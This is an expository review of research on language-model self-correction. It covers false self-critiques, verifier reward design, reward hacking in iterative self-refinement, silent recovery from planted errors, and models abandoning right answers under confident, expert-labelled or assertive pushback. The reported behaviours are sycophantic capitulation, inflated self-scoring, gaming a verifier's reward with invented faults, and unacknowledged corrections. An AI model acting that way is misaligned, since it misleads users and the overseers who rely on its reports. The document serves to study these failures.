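The Blocksworld results don't fit Stechly and colleagues' description of the differences between levels of feedback as very small. The model solved 60 problems when told only that its answer was wrong, 68 when simply asked again, and 87 when told the first error. Accurately identifying the failed step can evidently help a model that is able to use that information. But the accurate feedback came from the verifier, and GPT-4's own critiques of plans often misjudged whether an action was possible.

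### Materials science and trick questions

In *MatSciBench*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with newer models on 1,340 university-level problems in materials science. A typical problem is to find the minimum strength a steel needs, given its stiffness and the energy a spring made from it must absorb. Five models answered the 1,025 problems without images, looked for issues in their answers and then revised them. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1, Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Maverick, none of which writes a long reasoning trace before answering.

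Self-review turned 342 right answers into wrong ones and 233 wrong answers into right ones, for a net loss of 2.1 percentage points. Four of the five models scored lower with self-correction than with an ordinary prompt for step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 lost the most, falling from 67.0% to 62.8%, while Llama 4 Maverick gained 0.3 points. Judging from the published scores, the models lost about 10% of their right answers and corrected about 14% of their wrong ones. Accuracy fell even though the correction rate was higher, because the models started with about twice as many right answers as wrong ones.

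Zhang and colleagues also looked for the cause of each loss. In 69.6% of cases it was a false critique, in which the model reported a problem that the original answer didn't have and then "fixed" it. Needless changes to rounding or precision caused 8.7% of the losses, and new calculation errors caused 6.9%. A more careful rewrite would therefore not have prevented most of the losses.

In the successful reviews, the model mostly identified errors in formulas (28.6%), calculations (25.1%) or concepts (24.2%). When a wrong answer stayed wrong, the model had usually just repeated it (56.1%), and in another 28.1% of cases it gave a different wrong answer. Besides missing errors in wrong answers, the model also found fault with correct ones.

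Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, gave eight models a more open task than a materials problem, which has one right answer. Each model had to produce four items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test made of trick questions. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The first answer that comes to mind for the price of the ball is ten cents, but the right answer is five. A valid new item needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and it couldn't copy an existing test item.

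Three language models judged the items, and an item failed if any judge found a fault. The model that wrote the failed item then explained the failure, wrote advice for itself, and tried again with this advice in its prompt. The average pass rate across 64 sessions rose from 23.0% to 44.1%. But as with the answer key, outside judges picked out the failures and the models redid only those, so the pass rate could not have fallen.

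Judging from the figures, about 27% of the second attempts succeeded, compared with 23% of the first. When the models had to invent items, the success rate fell from 17% to about 13%. When they could search their knowledge for existing trick questions, it rose from 29% to about 44%. The models' advice may not have caused this increase, since a plain request to replace the failed items did about as well as two of the three kinds of advice. Written explanations of the failure had the highest average gain, but in six of the eight models their advantage could have been due to chance.

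Weatherhead and colleagues found that 484 of the 567 second attempts that failed (85%) fell into the same category as the first failure. This is the most quoted result, but it is quoted as if it covered all reflections. Some categories were so common that random failures would have matched 75% of the time, which leaves a real excess of about 11 points. In one example, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that a riddle about lily pads was widely shared but not part of the test, when it is one of the test's standard items. It justified the same riddle again on its second attempt, although it had the rule against using test items in its text both times.

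Several of the eight models, including o3 and o4-mini, were reasoning models, but they did no better at this than the others. For example, o3's average pass rate rose from 25.0% to 48.4%, while that of Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary chat model, rose from 25.0% to 52.3%. The judges were themselves language models and agreed only moderately with human raters, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

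### Second passes that helped

Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, obtained better results by combining self-review with a vote. The model first writes eight independent solutions to a mathematics problem. In each of four rounds, it then continues or rewrites each solution, criticises it and corrects it. The method selects the most common final answer. It uses no answer key or separate verifier, so this is intrinsic self-correction.

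The method sometimes scored much higher than a vote among eight unrevised solutions. Ministral-8B went from 27.5% to 42.5% on AMC, a set of competition problems. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, Llama 3.1 8B went from 49.8% to 56.2%, and the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 29.4% to 58.0%. On the hardest problems, from the AIME competition, the method often did no better than simpler methods, though each AIME set is so small that one problem changes the score by 3.3 percentage points.

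Bilal and colleagues explain why a second pass might help a model that has learned nothing new. Suppose that the answer a model tends towards is right with probability $\lambda$, but that with probability $h$ a slip turns it into one of the other $k-1$ possible answers. The accuracy of a single attempt is then

$$\lambda(1-h) + \frac{h(1-\lambda)}{k-1}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.8, $h$ is 0.2 and there are four possible answers, the model scores about 65%. A second pass that removed every slip would raise this to 80%, which is a plausible reason to expect some benefit from reviewing an answer. But a vote among independent attempts also cancels random slips, so this reason doesn't by itself favour revision over voting.

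The comparison is also uneven, because the full method generates 104 pieces of text and the vote among eight solutions generates only eight. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the method with a vote that used the same amount of computation. Perhaps a vote among 104 unrevised solutions would have done no better, since the team found that extra samples tend to repeat the same few lines of reasoning. But the results for debate on GSM8K show why that comparison is needed.

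In one test, the model revised each solution without a written critique of its faults. Qwen2.5-1.5B still reached 55.6% on MATH500, so the critique accounted for only 2.4 of the full method's 28.6-point gain over the vote. On AMC it accounted for 5 of 15 points. The critiques do seem to have helped, since the full method scored at least as high as the version without them in all ten comparisons, but most of the large gains came from revising the solutions.

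A request to reconsider can also come from outside the model and contain no new information. The "Are you sure?" test that Sharma and colleagues ran in 2023 was an early example. Laban and colleagues ran another, the FlipFlop experiment, the same year. According to Lee's summary, they found that models frequently abandoned right answers and that the wording of the challenge mattered. Such studies mostly counted the right answers that models lost, with less attention to the wrong ones they corrected.

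Lee's own experiment measured both how often a model gave up right answers and how often it repaired wrong ones, and the overall result depended on how much the model could write before it answered again. On the broad exam, 1,024-token replies raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 5.7 points. The model gave up 13.6% of its right answers, compared with 8.4% with 96-token replies, but was more than three times as likely to repair a wrong one. On school science questions, it lost 3.6% of its right answers at either length, while the share of wrong answers it repaired rose from 21.3% with the shorter replies to 49.6% with the longer ones. Qwen3-8B lost 2.6 points on the broad exam with the shorter replies and gained 3.8 with the longer ones.

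Lee read the model's first answer from its next-token probabilities straight after the question, so the model had no chance to reason until the user challenged it. OLMo-2 7B changed none of its answers when it had to respond to the challenge in the same immediate way, but it gave up almost a fifth of its correct ones when it could write a full reply. With a 96-token limit, Qwen3-4B was often cut off before it had finished and had to choose a letter based on an incomplete reply.

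Lee did not run a control with a second turn of the same length but no challenge. Without one, the results cannot rule out that 1,024 tokens of ordinary reasoning would have brought Qwen3-4B to the same accuracy, and that the user's doubt helped only by prompting the model to reason more.

### Why the results differ

Starting accuracy explains some of the disagreement, as the break-even rule predicts. With full replies, OLMo-2 7B changed a smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones on the science questions than on the broad exam, and corrected a larger share of its wrong answers. Yet its score fell slightly on the science questions and rose slightly on the exam, where its starting accuracy was only 59.0%. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

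In the materials science test, self-review lowered scores by 2.6 points on easy questions, 1.8 on medium ones and 1.1 on hard ones. Zhang and colleagues defined difficulty by how much models wrote in response. The loss was smaller on hard questions partly because models got fewer of them right at first, which left fewer right answers to spoil and more real errors to find. But a poor critic can still lower a score that starts low. GPT-4 began with only 16 correct graph colourings and had 2 after self-review. On Huang and colleagues' questions, Llama-2 began well below GPT-4 and lost far more.

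A new calculation helps when the first answer was hasty, and the evidence for self-review is strongest in those cases. Lee's models had done no written work before their first answers, and the solutions in *Refining Over Resampling* were rewritten repeatedly. The materials science models, however, had already reasoned step by step. A model that reviews finished reasoning has less left to discover, and it still risks producing a false critique.

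Outside checks have improved answers most consistently. A sound verifier raised GPT-4's score in every task that Stechly and colleagues tried. Running code is a weaker check, but it can also help. When the five models tested on materials science wrote and ran Python code instead of reviewing their answers, four improved by 0.7 to 2.7 points, and GPT-4.1 lost 0.1. Running the code doesn't show whether the model chose the right formula, but it does the arithmetic independently of the model.

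### What the scores leave unexplained

Even a complete count of right and wrong answers before and after a review doesn't show why the model changed them. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ each time, and someone asks it twice. The chance that it is right and then wrong is $p(1-p)$, the same as the chance that it is wrong and then right. Across many questions, then, asking again without any critique produces about as many new errors as corrections.

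GPT-3.5 changed about a quarter of its GSM8K answers over two rounds of review, with random variation in its choice of each token. Some of those answers would probably have changed anyway. In the materials science test, random variation could in principle account for all 233 repairs and a similar number of losses, but not for the 109 additional losses. Crediting the critiques with all 233 repairs assumes that no answer would have changed without a critique.

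Lee had the model always choose its most probable next token to avoid random variation, so something in the conversation must have changed its answers, though not necessarily the user's challenge. Qwen3-4B would have produced the same results if it had ignored both the user's doubt and its old answer, solved each question afresh, and correctly answered 86.4% of the questions it had first got right and 43.2% of those it had first got wrong. The results would also fit a model that looked for a specific error each time and changed its answer only when it found one.

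Reading the critique also doesn't show whether finding an error led the model to its new answer. When a model writes that it used the wrong formula and then gives the right answer, it may have corrected the answer because it found the error. But it could produce the same transcript and get the same score if it had solved the problem again, reached a different result, and described the difference as an error in the formula.

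## Why a model can write a convincing case against a correct answer

In the materials science test, false critiques accounted for about seven in ten of the right answers that models lost. There are at least five explanations for why a model writes them, or gives in to them:

- A request to find flaws presupposes that there are some.
- A model can learn the form of a critique from text without learning to detect the error.
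- The critic and the author share weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model), so they share gaps in knowledge.
- Training may reward the look of care.
- Once a critique is in the context, it influences the next answer whether or not it is true.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and they don't all account for the same failure. For example, a shared gap in knowledge better explains why a model misses an error than why it invents one.

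### A request that presupposes a fault

People mostly ask "What is wrong with this proof?" about flawed proofs, so a model trained to continue text in likely ways will tend to answer by naming a fault. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) warns that a model told to name three flaws in its answer may name three stylistic ones, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

Code review provides better evidence. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models a correct and a buggy program for each of more than 700 programming tasks and asked whether each program met its requirement. The shortest prompt required only a yes or no, a longer one also required a brief explanation, and the longest required the model to explain any failure and then fix the code. Models often rejected correct programs, and they misjudged more when the prompt required explanations and corrections.

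The longer prompts asked for the verdict first, so a model that followed the format answered yes or no before writing its critique. Writing the critique therefore can't have led it to the verdict. Expecting to have to explain and fix something seems to have been enough to bias the verdict. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) had already described this bias, and its remedy was to drop the required fix. In one of its prompts, the model first listed what the code was required to do and then checked the code against each item.

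The pressure to find fault can also come from an earlier conversation. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, had users tell a model how uncritical feedback had hurt them, for instance by letting them fail an exam. The model could write itself a note for later sessions, and 92% of these notes contained an explicit rule for judging the user's work. Five Claude models then assessed 40 sound arguments. Without a note, none of them reported flaws in more than 4% of cases. With one, Opus 4.7 did so in 60.5% and Sonnet 5 in 64.5%, although the arguments were the same. (The arguments were presented as the user's work, not the model's own, and another model judged whether the feedback alleged a flaw.)

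Models asked for criticism often give none. In the Self-Refine experiments, ChatGPT approved nearly all of its own mathematics. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that, in every pairing of models, critics endorsed wrong answers more often than they fabricated objections to correct ones. Leading requests make objections more likely, but neutral requests can also produce false critiques, and they lowered Llama-2's scores.

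### The form of a critique without the finding

Critics usually quote a step, name a type of error, supply a correction and perhaps apologise. A model could learn this pattern from marked homework, code reviews and forum replies without doing the calculation that would show whether the step was wrong. GPT-4's complaints about links that didn't exist in its graphs look like criticism of this kind.

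Training a model specifically as a critic doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to read a proof, list its faults and give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians had already scored the training proofs. With $s$ as the mathematicians' score and $s'$ as the verifier's, the reward was

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times (1 - |s' - s|)$$

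where $R_{\text{format}}$ checked that the reply contained certain set phrases and a score. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the listed faults exist. Given a flawed proof, the verifier could earn full reward by finding the right score and inventing the reasons for it.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether each reported fault was real and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The critiques' average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores remained as accurate as before. The real improvement may be smaller, because the ratings came from the same meta-verifier that the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from. The original loophole applied only to flawed proofs, because the verifier would have lost reward for marking a sound proof as flawed.

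Critics can reach a correct verdict for a bad reason. In the debate experiments, reviewers classed 30–75% of one weak pairing's correct rejections as "lucky", meaning the model hadn't done the work needed to justify them. *Critique to Verify* (2025) attributes this to the training data, arguing that labels of right and wrong don't teach a model why a solution is wrong.

Objections from stronger models are harder to dismiss in this way. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, read objections that four models had raised against olympiad-level proofs. Human graders had given the proofs full marks, so a benchmark would count every objection as false.

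| Model | Critical error or gap | Minor error | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Only the small Qwen model wrote mostly critiques that had the form of an objection but no substance. The samples are small, and the people who sorted the objections were also testing their own verification method, which looks better if the graders were wrong. Even so, some published counts of false critiques probably include critiques that found real errors the answer key missed.

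### Planted errors and silent repairs

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) looked for error detection inside the model instead of in the text it writes. The study used Qwen3-4B and three versions of DeepSeek-R1, all open models that write a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text before the final answer. For each problem, GPT-5 wrote the start of a trace containing an arithmetic mistake, and the model had to continue from there.

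In one problem, a woman collects 16 eggs a day, eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The planted text adds 3 and 4 to make 6. One of the R1 models continued from this error and reached $20 in its trace. It then gave the correct final answer, $18, with no mention of a mistake.

On school arithmetic, the R1 models gave a right final answer after a wrong trace, without acknowledging the mistake, in 55% to 78% of cases. They openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B made more open corrections (42.7%) and fewer silent ones (20.1%).

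To test whether the models had memorised the answers to well-known problems, Phan and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the problems with new numbers and settings. The R1 models still recovered silently about 70% of the time. To test whether the models were ignoring the trace and solving the question again, they hid the question and left only the faulty trace. The largest R1 model still recovered in 66.8% of cases, compared with 74.0% with the question visible.

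That second test is less conclusive than it seems, because a model can correct the sum without having noticed that it was wrong. The trace still contains both numbers, the three eggs the woman eats and the four more she uses, so the model can add them correctly the second time.

Phan and colleagues then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a model's activations, to identify runs in which the model recovered from a planted error. Every run contained such an error, so the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising faulty text. On new arithmetic problems, it ranked a recovered run above an unrecovered one 89% to 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But Phan and colleagues took the activations from the final answer, where a recovered run already contains the corrected sum, so the probe may have detected the correction rather than whatever caused it.

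The most persuasive part of the study is an intervention. Phan and colleagues averaged the activations over many recovered runs and subtracted the average for the same problems without a planted error. They called the result a critique vector, $v$. They could then change a model's activations $h$ as it worked,

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

with a positive $\alpha$ to strengthen whatever the vector represents and a negative one to weaken it. They gave the models a separate set of written solutions and asked for the first wrong step, or −1 if there was none. Adding the vector raised accuracy by 1.8 to 2.5 points in the four models, and subtracting it lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 4.2 points. A vector made from the word "wrong" had no consistent effect.

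The models had to name the exact step where the error occurred, so the vector would have helped little if it had only made them readier to object. With the vector added, Qwen3-4B rejected correct solutions somewhat more often, so the vector may partly increase readiness to object. Still, the results are hard to explain unless these models have some real ability to detect errors, even if strengthening it had only a small effect.

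### An author and critic with the same weights

A model that rechecks its own work may repeat its first mistake. Tayal and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that self-correction gets worse, especially in smaller models, when the critic has the same blind spots as the model that wrote the answer, and that internal feedback can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

A critic with the same beliefs as the author should approve the author's correct answers, so shared gaps in knowledge don't immediately explain false critiques. They may explain them when the model's knowledge is shaky rather than absent. The model might then lean towards the right answer on one pass and away from it on the next, with no other information to decide between them.

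The planted errors offer some support for shared gaps. When nobody had altered its trace, the largest R1 model's reasoning reached a wrong conclusion on 5.5% of the school arithmetic problems. Its final answer corrected only about one in eleven of these errors, compared with 74% of the planted ones. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a model's own mistakes tend to fall on the problems it finds hardest.

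A shared weakness could also lead a model to overrate its work. An early attempt to measure this was by Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, who had six models translate, write and solve mathematics problems, then score and revise their own output for up to ten rounds. They defined self-bias as the average gap between the model's score $\hat\theta_i$ for an output and its true quality $\theta_i$:

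$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta_i]-\theta_i\right)$$

An average can hide a lopsided pattern, such as many small overestimates and a few large underestimates. They therefore also measured skewness, which is 0 when the overestimates and underestimates mirror each other and 1 when every score is too high by the same amount.

Both measures generally grew over the rounds. An automatic metric approximated the true quality of most translations, but a graduate student also scored 50 Yoruba–English examples from before the first revision and after the tenth. On a scale from −25 to 0, GPT-4's average overestimate grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6. The student found no measurable improvement in the translations.

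Xu and colleagues attribute this to models favouring their own output, but their measure can't distinguish that from a model scoring all output generously. The loop also kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. Even an impartial judge's scores would drift upwards under that rule, because the revisions it happened to overrate would be more likely to be kept.

Using a different model as the critic doesn't always help much. *ACT as Human* (2025), a study of image labelling, compares GPT-4o's criticism of its own labels with criticism from the best other model for each task. On one large image set, GPT-4o raised 2,805 false alarms and the other critic raised 2,692, a difference of 4%. The difference was 5% on a second set and 16% on a set of car pictures. Models that learn from similar data may share many of the same gaps, even when different developers made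 the models.

Shared weights don't rule out useful self-criticism either. Shao and colleagues found that their proof-writing model at first tended to call its own proofs correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They then trained it to assess its own work, and the final model both wrote and checked proofs. The proofs it rated highest were better than its average ones, and its best work scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition.

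### Rewards for looking careful

Developers often train assistants on human preferences, with raters choosing the better of two replies. A reply that expresses doubt about an answer and then revises it can look conscientious, especially to a rater who doesn't check whether the original answer was wrong. If raters reward this, the model will learn to do it more often, whether or not there is an error to correct.

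Long before language models existed, orators knew that self-correction could persuade. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) discusses epanorthosis, the rhetorical figure in which speakers return to what they have just said to strengthen, soften or retract it. The Roman teacher Quintilian observed that pretending to regret a remark makes a speech seem unprepared, so the speaker seems less calculating to the judge. Boggia argues that language models overuse the figure, and that preference training is probably the main cause.

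Boggia's evidence for that cause is indirect. He extends a finding about overused words such as "delve" to a whole construction, but the researchers who studied those words hadn't established why models overuse them. He also didn't compare models before and after preference training.

Boggia measured how often three Claude models and human writers used phrases of the form "not X, but Y". In speeches, the models used 33.5 per 10,000 words and the humans 14.9. In informal answers to questions, the models used 1.3 and the humans 8.2. The other five genres he compared showed no clear difference, and Boggia says that neither of these two differences would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for running seven tests. Using these phrases is also different from retracting an answer. If anything, the question-and-answer results count against his theory as an account of self-critique,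 since that genre is closest to what assistants usually write.

The reward used to train the DeepSeekMath-V2 verifier is a clearer example of one that a critic could satisfy by looking thorough. But training can also push models towards approval. Shao and colleagues report that models trained only to reach correct final answers often accept proofs with obvious flaws. Preference training is a plausible explanation for false critiques, but so far the case for it rests mostly on analogy, because there is little evidence comparing the number of false critiques before and after such training.

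### The critique as part of the next prompt

The refine step takes the critique as input, so an instruction in the critique to multiply the total by 15 makes the model more likely to write 15, whether or not that number belongs in the problem.

The planted errors show how strong this influence can be. The largest R1 model's traces reached the right conclusion 94.5% of the time without them, but less than 6% of the time with one false sum near the start. The influence has limits, though, because the final answer was often still right.

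Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, studied how context affects revision over several rounds. Reward hacking here means the score goes up while the quality it is supposed to measure does not. One model acted as both author and judge, and revised 23 college application essays five times each. People with humanities backgrounds graded the results against the same criteria, three to an essay.

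With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. When Pan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 grade each essay without seeing the earlier drafts and feedback, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The weights were the same in both cases, so shared weights alone can't explain the inflation, which seems to have depended on what the judge had read.

More context did not always make the gap worse. The gap appeared when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, even just one each, but it was no longer statistically significant when one saw three rounds and the other saw one. Pan and colleagues suspected that a shared history leads both roles to misread the criteria in the same way. GPT-4 inflated its scores less than GPT-3.5 did, and human graders also liked its later essays better.

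*ProofCouncil* (2026) reports a similar effect of history in an agent for open mathematical problems. The agent uses two kinds of critic, one that remembers earlier exchanges and one that starts afresh. On one problem, the critic with a memory accepted seven intermediate versions of a solution that human referees later judged incomplete, while the fresh critic rejected all seven. This is only one problem, and on another the agent's critic rejected every version of a solution that the referees considered correct apart from minor revisions.

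Context is a better explanation for why a false critique succeeds than for why the model writes one. It also isn't the only source of inflated scores, because in Xu and colleagues' loop the model saw only the latest draft or feedback at each step, and its overestimates still grew.

### Favouring and condemning the same text

Models overrate their own work, yet they also condemn it. Both are possible because a critic's judgement depends on how well it tells right answers from wrong ones and on how much suspicion it needs before it objects. A change of prompt can make a model object more or less readily without changing how well it tells right answers from wrong ones.

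Suppose a model gives each of its own answers a suspicion score. The scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for right answers and 0.5 for wrong ones, so the model can barely tell them apart. If it objects only to answers that score above 1.5, it objects to 7% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones, and seems to favour its own work. If telling it to find flaws lowers the threshold to −1, it objects to 84% of right answers and 93% of wrong ones. It now seems harsh, but it is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

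Liang and colleagues shifted the same models' preferences in both directions. After users asked for kindness, the models preferred the user's poem over a better one 26 to 35 percentage points more often. After users complained about soft feedback, the models became less likely to prefer the user's poem even when it was the better one. Opus 4.7 chose it 24% of the time, down from 55%.

Both attitudes can appear in a single run. In an example from Xu and colleagues, GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. Its first translation described the mice as developing diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the human rater took off 11 points. Two revisions later, the translation still had this error and the human rater still took off 11 points, but GPT-4 found nothing wrong.

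## Experiments that vary the wording of a criticism

A false critique can change a model's answer through its claim or its wording. To separate the two effects, researchers keep the claim fixed and vary only the wording, for example by changing the tone, certainty, politeness or named source. If the answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference.

Three objections to the correct answer in the fence exchange would make a small experiment of this kind:

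- "It might be 10 posts."
- "It's obviously 10 posts."
- "A fencing contractor says it's 10 posts."

All three objections give the same wrong number without reporting a count. A model that keeps its answer of 11 after the first objection but switches to 10 after the second has responded to the speaker's certainty. "I walked along the fence and counted 10" would not belong on the list because it also reports an observation.

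Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, vary only how certain the user sounds. Their reason is that a model that revises its answer because of new evidence or a good argument is behaving rationally, while one that revises because the user sounds certain is giving in to social pressure. This is slightly too strict. If people who write "definitely" are right more often than people who write "might", the word is weak evidence, and a small shift would be reasonable, though a large one would not.

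### Nineteen ways to make a false claim

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, compared 19 ways of wording a false claim, which varied along four dimensions. They replaced each of 3,462 facts, such as "Paris is the capital of France", with a false claim and wrote it in all 19 ways.

| Dimension | What varies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Sentence structure | "Remember that London is…", "Isn't London…?", "Suppose London is…" |
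| Evidentiality | Claimed source | "According to the World Factbook…", "My brother believes…", "I've heard that…" |
| Epistemic stance | Certainty | "definitely", "might be" |
| Tone | Style | formal, informal, poetic, sarcastic, emotional, child-directed, social media |

After reading one of these sentences, the model answered two yes-or-no questions in separate prompts, one asking whether Paris is the capital and the other whether London is. It followed the false claim if it said no to Paris and yes to London, and it followed its memory if it did the reverse. With $C$ and $M$ as the numbers of cases of each kind, the rate of following the claim is

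$$\text{CFR} = \frac{C}{C+M}$$

Du and colleagues counted only facts that the model got right when it wasn't shown the false claim. They tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and dropped two that got too few of the facts right.

Child-directed, imperative, formal and emotional wordings ranked reliably high on average across the other 16, as did appeals to authority and suppositions. Weak certainty, questions, counterfactuals and reports of someone else's belief ranked reliably low. The statistical test compares rankings, so it shows which wordings tend to rank higher but not how many answers they change. The larger Llama and Gemma models followed false claims less often than the smaller ones. Training a model to follow instructions usually had the same effect, but it made Qwen3-8B follow false claims about 18 points more often.

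Some of the 19 types change more than style. After "Suppose London is the capital of France", a model may answer London because it is following the instruction, not because the sentence persuaded it. A counterfactual such as "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France" doesn't claim that London is the capital, so a model that ignores it has interpreted it correctly. Comparing "might be" with "definitely" is a cleaner test of style. Hedging made a claim less persuasive, but "definitely" wasn't among the wordings that ranked reliably high. Sarcasm didn't rank reliably low, although a sarcastic speaker means the opposite of the literal statement.

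### Stating an answer and asking for a check

In that experiment, the model read the false claim before answering. Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026), in *AfriSyCo*, tested claims that arrive after an answer, as a critique does. They gave seven open models 100 multiple-choice questions in six African languages, including Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba, and analysed the 1,415 cases in which the first answer was right. An English follow-up then named a wrong option. It presented the option either as a possibility ("Candidate answer") or as correct ("Correct answer"), with or without an instruction to verify the question independently. The table gives the share of cases in which the model chose the wrong option, averaged over three sets of wordings.

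| Wrong option | No request to verify | Request to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Offered as a possibility | 54.1% | 26.8% |
| Stated as correct | 74.7% | 67.0% |

The request to verify halved the damage when the follow-up presented the wrong option only as a possibility, but reduced it by less than 8 points when the follow-up stated that the option was correct. Adding the request therefore increased the effect of the assertive wording from 20.5 points to 40.2. Every follow-up told the model to give only its answer, so the model had no room to write out a check.

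The 54.1% comes from prompts that still suggested an option. In another part of the study, with follow-ups in the African languages, models that were only asked the question again chose the wrong option at least once in three turns in 14.5% of cases. The prompts differed in other ways, but naming an option probably accounts for much of the 54.1%, even when the prompt doesn't assert anything.

In 2,626 cases where the first answer was wrong, Awuni and colleagues also compared follow-ups that endorsed the right answer with follow-ups that endorsed another wrong one. Assertive wording increased the follow-up's influence by about the same amount in both, with an estimated difference of 1.1 points that could easily be chance. One would expect wording that contains no evidence to be equally influential whether the answer it endorses is right or wrong.

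The size of the effect varied widely with the wording and the model. It was 42.5, 28.5 and 20.1 points across the three sets of wordings, and ranged from 9.2 to 47.0 points across the seven models. The set with the smallest effect told the model to "treat" the wrong option as correct, so some models may have been following an instruction rather than reassessing the answer. In Twi, one paraphrase of an assertive follow-up cut Qwen3-8B's choices of the wrong option from 70.8% to 4.2% on the same 48 cases. A single prompt is therefore a poor measure of how susceptible a model is to pushback.

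### When a claimed source deserves weight

People who measure a fence are right about its size more often than people who guess, so "I measured it" can be a good reason to reconsider. On yes-or-no questions, disagreement from a source that is right 90% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the model's, counts as much as an objection from the discriminating critic. If the model is right 80% of the time, disagreement from a source that is right 60% of the time lowers the probability that the model's answer is correct from 0.80 to 0.73. The model should switch its answer only if the source is more accurate than the model.

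Anyone can type "I'm an expert", though. If half of the people who say so are right 90% of the time and the rest are guessing, the group is right 70% of the time, and a model with 80% accuracy should keep its answer but be less confident in it.

Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, measured how calling a critic a specialist affects a model's answers. They used 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. Another assistant then disagreed without giving a reason. GPT-4o-mini gave up 10.0% of its right answers when the prompt described this assistant only as "another assistant", and 16.9% when the prompt called it a specialist in the field.

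In a stricter version, the anonymous source and the expert gave the same two-sentence argument, with only the description of the source changed. The expert label still raised reversals by 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points in three commercial models, and by an average of 2.0 points in four newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.8.

It is hard to call the models foolish for this. In the experiment, the other assistant always disagreed, whether the model was right or wrong, so its disagreement carried no information. But the models couldn't know that, and outside an experiment a specialist's disagreement would often be informative. It is fairer to criticize them for not checking the excerpt, which they had.

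More reversals also didn't always lower accuracy. The expert label lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 5.2 points, but it made Claude Sonnet 4 reverse its answers 2.6 points more often with no measurable change in accuracy. Gemini 2.0 Flash reversed less often with the label and became more accurate. Expert disagreement as a whole, including the label, lowered accuracy in all five models of the main test, by 1.9 to 16.1 points. None of them was selective enough in changing wrong answers rather than right ones to avoid a net loss.

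*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attributed the same wrong option to either an expert or a majority, and the expert influenced every model more. Earlier results were less clear. According to *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that users' opinions could override a model's knowledge whether or not the user claimed expertise, and that "I think" influenced models more than a report of someone else's opinion. The second finding fits the low rank of "My brother believes" in Du and colleagues' list.

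### Politeness, authority and confidence scores

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, put models under pressure for longer. Six models answered 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medicine and hateful language, then faced up to four arguments in a row for the wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote the arguments. It also rewrote them in a polite tone or with statistics added, and other versions attributed them to an authority or to a member of the model's own group. (The added statistics were new content, so that version didn't hold the argument fixed.)

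After each argument, a separate prompt asked for a plain yes or no, and the researchers read the answer from the model's token probabilities. This would detect a changed answer even if the model's written reply rejected the argument. The resistance score is the percentage of questions on which the arguments had not changed a right answer to a wrong one by the fourth turn.

Politeness usually made the arguments less persuasive. Judging from the published scores, resistance was higher with the polite version in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. On general knowledge, the resistance score of the small model Llama 3.2-3B rose from 4.3% to 23.5%, but GPT-4o-mini's score on medical questions fell from 42.9% to 32.4%. Naming an authority lowered resistance in 12 of the 18 combinations but raised it for Mistral 7B on all three datasets. Because these effects differ between models, a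 developer who wants to know how a particular model responds to tone will have to test it.

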